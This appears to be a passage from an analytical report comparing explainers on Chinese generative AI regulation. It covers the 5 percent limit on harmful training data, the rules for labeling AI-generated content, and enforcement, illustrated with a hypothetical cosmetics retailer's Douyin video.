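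It is unclear how the overlap arose. Web articles often lose links and credits when someone copies or reformats them, so the original may have acknowledged both sources. It is also unclear whether Covington's post or China Briefing's article came first. But a manager who finds that the two agree should not treat this as independent confirmation. They would do better to read Covington for Article 20 and PwC for the foreign investment clause, which Covington's post also omits.

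### The 5 percent test

China Briefing's *China Releases New Draft Regulations on Generative AI* covers a text that a national standards committee, known as TC260, published on May 23, 2024. The text is a draft of a recommended standard, not regulations. The article uses "regulations" in both its headline and its body, although it also correctly says that the draft serves as a reference for providers and authorities.

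A company that ignored the standard might still have trouble completing its model filing. The filing includes a safety assessment, and in February 2024 TC260 had issued a forerunner to the standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, for providers to use in that assessment.

The most concrete rule in the article is a limit on illegal or harmful training data. A provider must assess a source before collecting data from it, and avoid the source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful. After collection, the provider checks the data again and may not use them for training if they exceed the same limit.

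Suppose the cosmetics retailer wants to train its chatbot on posts from a beauty forum. Its staff read 1,000 posts chosen at random. If they mark 62 as illegal or harmful (6.2 percent), the retailer can't download posts from the forum, but if they mark only 42 (4.2 percent), it can. Most of the posts it downloads might then come from a section full of insults and fake reviews. If a new sample of 1,000 downloaded posts contains 70 bad ones, the retailer can't train on that batch, even though the forum passed the first check.

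China Briefing reports that providers must filter all training data before use, with keywords, classification software or human reviewers. They must therefore filter out bad posts even from a source that passes the 5 percent limit, which only tests whether the source is clean enough to use.

The article doesn't say how large a sample should be, though the size can decide a close case. If 42 posts in a sample of 1,000 are bad, the true share for the whole forum could plausibly be from about 3 to 5.4 percent, so a cautious company would read more posts.

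China Briefing's list of "harmful" content includes violence and pornography, but also content that undermines national unity, infringes copyright, breaches business ethics or harms someone's reputation. An archive of foreign news could count as harmful because of its reporting on Taiwan, and a collection of pirated novels because of copyright. The draft also asks providers to combine foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data, so a foreign company could not reuse its training data from home unchanged.

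The final version is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. It sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services. According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation from a Georgetown University research center, the standard is based on the February 2024 document, which covers training data, models, safety measures and how to assess them. Linklaters' *China* reports that companion standards on data annotation and training data took effect the same day. The 5 percent figure in China Briefing's article comes from the draft, so a company preparing a filing should check the final text for the limit.

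### Pioneers and small providers

China Briefing ends its article on the final Measures by advising companies to see China as a pioneer in AI regulation instead of seeing the rules as restrictive. The two views are compatible, because China was the first country with binding rules on generative AI, according to the IAPP, and those rules restrict what a chatbot can say and when a company can launch it.

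PwC also called the Measures pioneering, so the tone is common among firms that advise on China. Sheehan's paper is much less flattering. Sheehan concluded that China's AI rules aimed above all to make the technology serve the Party's agenda, especially its control of information, and that being a global model for regulation was only a "nice-to-have". China Briefing's article follows the paper closely elsewhere but leaves out both findings.

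The 2024 article discusses costs more openly. It predicts that data filtering, consent and monitoring will require significant investment in technology and staff. It says small and medium-sized providers may struggle, and the market may consolidate because larger companies can absorb the expense more easily. It concludes that the requirements offer "greater opportunities" in the long run because providers that comply can win users' trust.

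That may be true for the companies that survive the consolidation. A small foreign provider would want to know whether it is likely to survive, but the article doesn't estimate the cost of compliance or the value of the trust that compliance is supposed to earn.

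## What the explainers say about labeling AI-generated content

All four instruments that China Briefing explains require someone to label AI-generated content, and the duty predates them all. A 2019 rule on online audio and video required "prominent" labels on inauthentic material made with deep learning or virtual reality, according to ocpl's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*.

China Briefing gave the labeling duty little space at first. Huld's article on the Algorithm Provisions leaves it out, and the next two explainers on final rules give it a sentence or two each. By October 2026, labeling had become a main theme of the site's coverage.

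### Three early explainers

Article 9 of the Algorithm Provisions requires a provider that finds AI-generated information without a prominent label to label it before passing it on (Cyberspace Administration of China, *Internet Information Service Algorithm Recommendation Management Regulations*, 2022). Huld's table row for Article 9 omits this requirement and covers only the article's rules on illegal and undesirable content. In early 2022, the requirement would have mattered mainly to platforms that hosted other people's videos and pictures.

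In its deep synthesis article, China Briefing says that labels are mandatory and gives examples, such as simulated voices and altered faces. It doesn't explain that the rule has two kinds of label. Article 16 requires providers to put a technical mark that doesn't interfere with use on everything their service generates or edits. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label where the result could confuse or mislead the public.

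One of the examples is also misleading. China Briefing says the label is needed for conversation or writing that simulates "the style of a real person". But Article 17 covers software that writes as a human would, whether or not it imitates anyone in particular. A company with an ordinary customer service chatbot could conclude from China Briefing's description that the bot needs no label.

China Briefing also gets the history slightly wrong. It describes the 2019 rule as a ban on using computer-generated media to spread rumors, and presents alerting viewers to synthetic material as an emphasis of the new rule. The 2019 rule had already required such alerts for almost three years.

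The bigger problem for a foreign brand is that the article lists responsibilities for providers but none for users, although it names both as the main groups the rule regulates. It defines users to include organizations that publish synthetic content, so a brand that makes its advertisements with somebody else's AI tool is a user.

China Briefing's July 2023 article covers the subject in one sentence, which correctly reports that Article 12 of the Generative AI Measures requires providers to tag generated content as the Deep Synthesis Provisions prescribe. Readers then have to look up those provisions, perhaps in the explainer that merges the two kinds of label. The article mostly uses "labeling" to mean annotating training data, a different duty with a different Chinese name, so searching the page for "labeling" would mainly turn up instructions for annotators.

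### How the Labeling Measures work

Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) reports that the CAC and three other agencies published the Labeling Measures on March 14, 2025. According to Inside Privacy, the measures put the labeling requirements of the three earlier rules into practice. The main change is that the measures give a duty to everyone in the chain from the software that makes a file to the platform that shows it.

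The software comes first. Its provider must add an *explicit label*, which people can see or hear, wherever Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions calls for a conspicuous one. The position depends on the type of content, as set out in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an English translation:

| Content | Where the explicit label goes |
|---|---|
| Text | At the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between, or in the interface around the text |
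| Audio | A spoken notice or a sound signal at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between, or a notice in the interface |
| Image | At a suitable place in the picture |
| Video | On the opening frame and at a suitable place around the player |
| Virtual scene | At a suitable place on the opening screen |

If users can download or copy the content, the file they take away must carry the explicit label too.

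The provider must also add an *implicit label* to the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored inside it. This label states that AI made the content and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number for the item. The Measures also encourage providers to use digital watermarks, but don't require them.

When somebody uploads the file, the platform checks the metadata and sorts the content into one of three groups:

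- **Confirmed.** The metadata contains an implicit label. The platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated.
- **Possible.** The metadata contains no such label, but the user has declared that the content is AI-generated. The platform tells viewers that it may be.
- **Suspected.** There is no implicit label and no declaration, but the platform finds an explicit label or other traces of AI. It tells viewers that it suspects AI.

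The rules therefore treat a user's statement that content is AI-generated as weaker evidence than metadata, which is odd because the user usually knows how the content was made. In all three cases the platform adds its own name or code and a reference number to the metadata.

Users must declare AI-generated content when they publish it and label it with the platform's tool. Nobody may maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so. App stores must ask developers whether an app offers AI generation and, if so, check the documents on how it labels its output. The cosmetics retailer's shopping app would face this check because of its make-up tool.

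The one exception is that a provider may supply content without the explicit label if the user asks for it and the user agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labeling. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* (2025) notes that the provider must then keep logs for at least six months.

The mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, uses measurements to define "suitable" and "prominent". Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* includes an English translation of the standard. A written label must indicate both that AI was involved and that the content is generated or synthetic. On images and videos, the height of the letters must be at least 5 percent of the picture's shortest side, and a video must show the label for at least two seconds at normal speed. An audio file can use the Morse code for "AI" instead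 of a spoken notice.

The standard also sets the format of the metadata, including a digit that marks material as confirmed, possible or suspected AI-generated content. At the same time, the agencies released a practice guide on the codes that identify providers, according to HSF Kramer's *China Releases Laws to Mandate Labelling of AIGC*.

These codes help officials trace where a video came from but are of little use to someone scrolling through videos. Yu Yonghe, head of the CAC's network management technology bureau, was open about this in a February 2026 article. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* summarizes him as saying that the system is meant to establish what is AI-generated, who generated it and where it came from. A foreign company should assume that a labeled file can be traced to the tool that made it and perhaps, through the tool's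 logs, to the company's account.

### A lipstick video on Douyin

Suppose the cosmetics retailer wants a 20-second video for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Its marketing team in Shanghai types a description into a Chinese video generator, which produces footage of a woman who doesn't exist putting on a real lipstick.

The video generator's provider has to put an explicit label on the opening frame and an implicit label in the metadata. If the video measures 1,080 by 1,920 pixels, the letters of the explicit label must be at least 54 pixels high. The retailer's marketing team may ask for a copy without the explicit label. The provider can agree, but the retailer is then responsible for the explicit label, and the metadata must still contain the implicit one.

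The retailer declares the AI content when it uploads the video. Douyin reads the metadata, classes the video as confirmed and adds a notice. Xiong's *The Label Mandate* describes the notice as a small, semi-transparent line in the lower left corner saying that the work contains AI-generated content.

Labeling is less straightforward if the head office in Europe makes the video with a tool that is not offered in mainland China. The tool's maker has no duty to add Chinese metadata, so the file will probably arrive without any. The retailer still has to declare the use of AI, and Douyin would then class the video as possible AI content. If the retailer didn't declare it, Douyin might still label the video, because it detects and labels AI content that creators fail to declare (Caixin Global, 2025). The advertisement would then run with a notice that Douyin suspected it was AI-generated.

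China Briefing's three early explainers came out before the Labeling Measures, so they could not have described this procedure. But older rules already contained several of the duties, and a brand that read the explainers would have learned only some of them:

| Who | Duty | In the early explainers? |
|---|---|---|
| Video generator | Add a conspicuous label | Yes |
| Video generator | Add a technical label that does not disturb the user | Not as a separate duty |
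| Retailer | Leave the labels in place | No, although the Deep Synthesis Provisions already banned removing them |
| Retailer | Declare AI content when uploading | No, new in 2025 |
| Douyin | Label AI content that arrives without a label | No, although Article 9 of the Algorithm Provisions required it |
| Douyin | Check metadata and sort content into three groups | No, new in 2025 |

The retailer would have learned that somebody had to label the video, and might reasonably have left the labeling to the software company. That was a fairly safe reading in 2023. Since September 2025, a retailer following it has been in breach whenever it uploads an AI-made video without a declaration.

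A later article fills in a neighboring part of the picture. China Briefing's *China Livestream Advertising* (2026), also by Huld, explains rules on selling through livestreams that took effect on February 1, 2026. If the retailer recorded a livestream and cut it into a product clip, the clip would now count as commercial advertising, and so would a text summary of the broadcast. Huld warns that brands will find some of the content rules hard to enforce in an unscripted broadcast, which is practical and specific. (The article dates the rules to January 2025, probably a slip for 2026, since the CAC page it links to is from that January.)

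Under the proposed livestreaming rules that Marketing-Interactive described, sellers using an AI presenter would have to keep reminding viewers that the presenter was AI-generated, rather than only labeling the opening frame.

### The same readers, advised by a law firm

Arlo Kipfer wrote Harris Sliwoski's *China's New AI Labeling Rules* for foreign companies in September 2025, nine days after the Measures took effect. Harris Sliwoski, a US law firm, has much the same commercial interest as Dezan Shira because it also sells advice on China. But its note is much closer to what the cosmetics retailer needs, partly because Kipfer could work from the finished rules.

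The explainer takes the perspective of companies that publish content. It lists platforms where the rules will affect brands, including Douyin, WeChat, Xiaohongshu and the shopping sites Tmall and JD.com. It recommends that companies audit how they produce content, cover labeling in their contracts with agencies and influencers, and prepare to fix a post quickly and document the correction if a platform takes it down.

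The advice on contracts is probably the most valuable. If the retailer pays an influencer to post the lipstick video, the influencer uploads it and so has to declare it as AI-generated. The influencer can't do that reliably unless the retailer or its agency tells them that the woman in the video is artificial. China Briefing's early explainers wouldn't lead a brand to think about this, because they treat labeling as a technical task for providers.

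The law firm's note also gets the Chinese title of the Measures slightly wrong, adding a word for "administrative" and omitting the word for "synthetic". It says that internal documents don't need labels. This is right about the company's own duty, but a document that staff download from a public Chinese chatbot should already contain a label.

The tone is also very different. Kipfer opens by asking whether the reader's China content strategy is "about to break" and predicts major problems for companies that treat compliance as optional. China Briefing's early explainers are calmer and more likely to present the rules as an opportunity. Harris Sliwoski also has a commercial interest in its alarming tone, but a manager who read that note would at least check the next video before posting it.

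### Enforcement and the evidence so far

Caixin Global reported in early September 2025 that the AI developers DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and SenseTime and the platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu had taken steps to comply with the labeling rules. These steps included watermarks, disclaimers and detection tools.

*China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC sanctioned the video editor Jianying and the generator Jimeng AI for labeling violations. Both belong to ByteDance, which also owns Douyin. A brand therefore can't assume that a file from a famous Chinese tool is labeled correctly, and should check it before uploading. In May, Lexology's *China makes AI labelling a compliance priority for online platforms* (2026) reported that the CAC had expanded enforcement and was scrutinizing both metadata and platforms more closely.

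The largest figures come from a national campaign against the misuse of AI. By early September 2026, the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to People's Daily Online's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). But the campaign's listed targets are false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors. Some of this content presumably lacked labels too, but the totals don't show how much, or how many companies faced action only for a missing label. ocpl describes compliance as a spectrum and attributes most of the deterrence to such campaigns.

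It is harder to tell whether the labels protect viewers. Asia News Network's *Is this singer real?* recounts that in November 2025, two months after the Measures took effect, several livestreams used deepfakes of the actress Wen Zhengrong to sell products. In May 2026, OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Experts and Scenes Used in Chinese Livestream E-Commerce Deceive Consumers* (2026) recorded sellers who used AI-made backgrounds to mislead shoppers about where goods came from. These cases show that sellers were still deceiving shoppers with AI months after labels became compulsory. Two cases can't show how often labels fail, though, and labels may have prevented other deceptions that nobody recorded.

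This is unsurprising given the system's design. A screen recording of a video normally loses the original metadata, and a seller who wants to pass off a deepfake of an actress as real will not declare it, so the platform has to rely on its detection software. The cosmetics retailer has no reason to hide that its model is artificial, so it will declare it and get the label.
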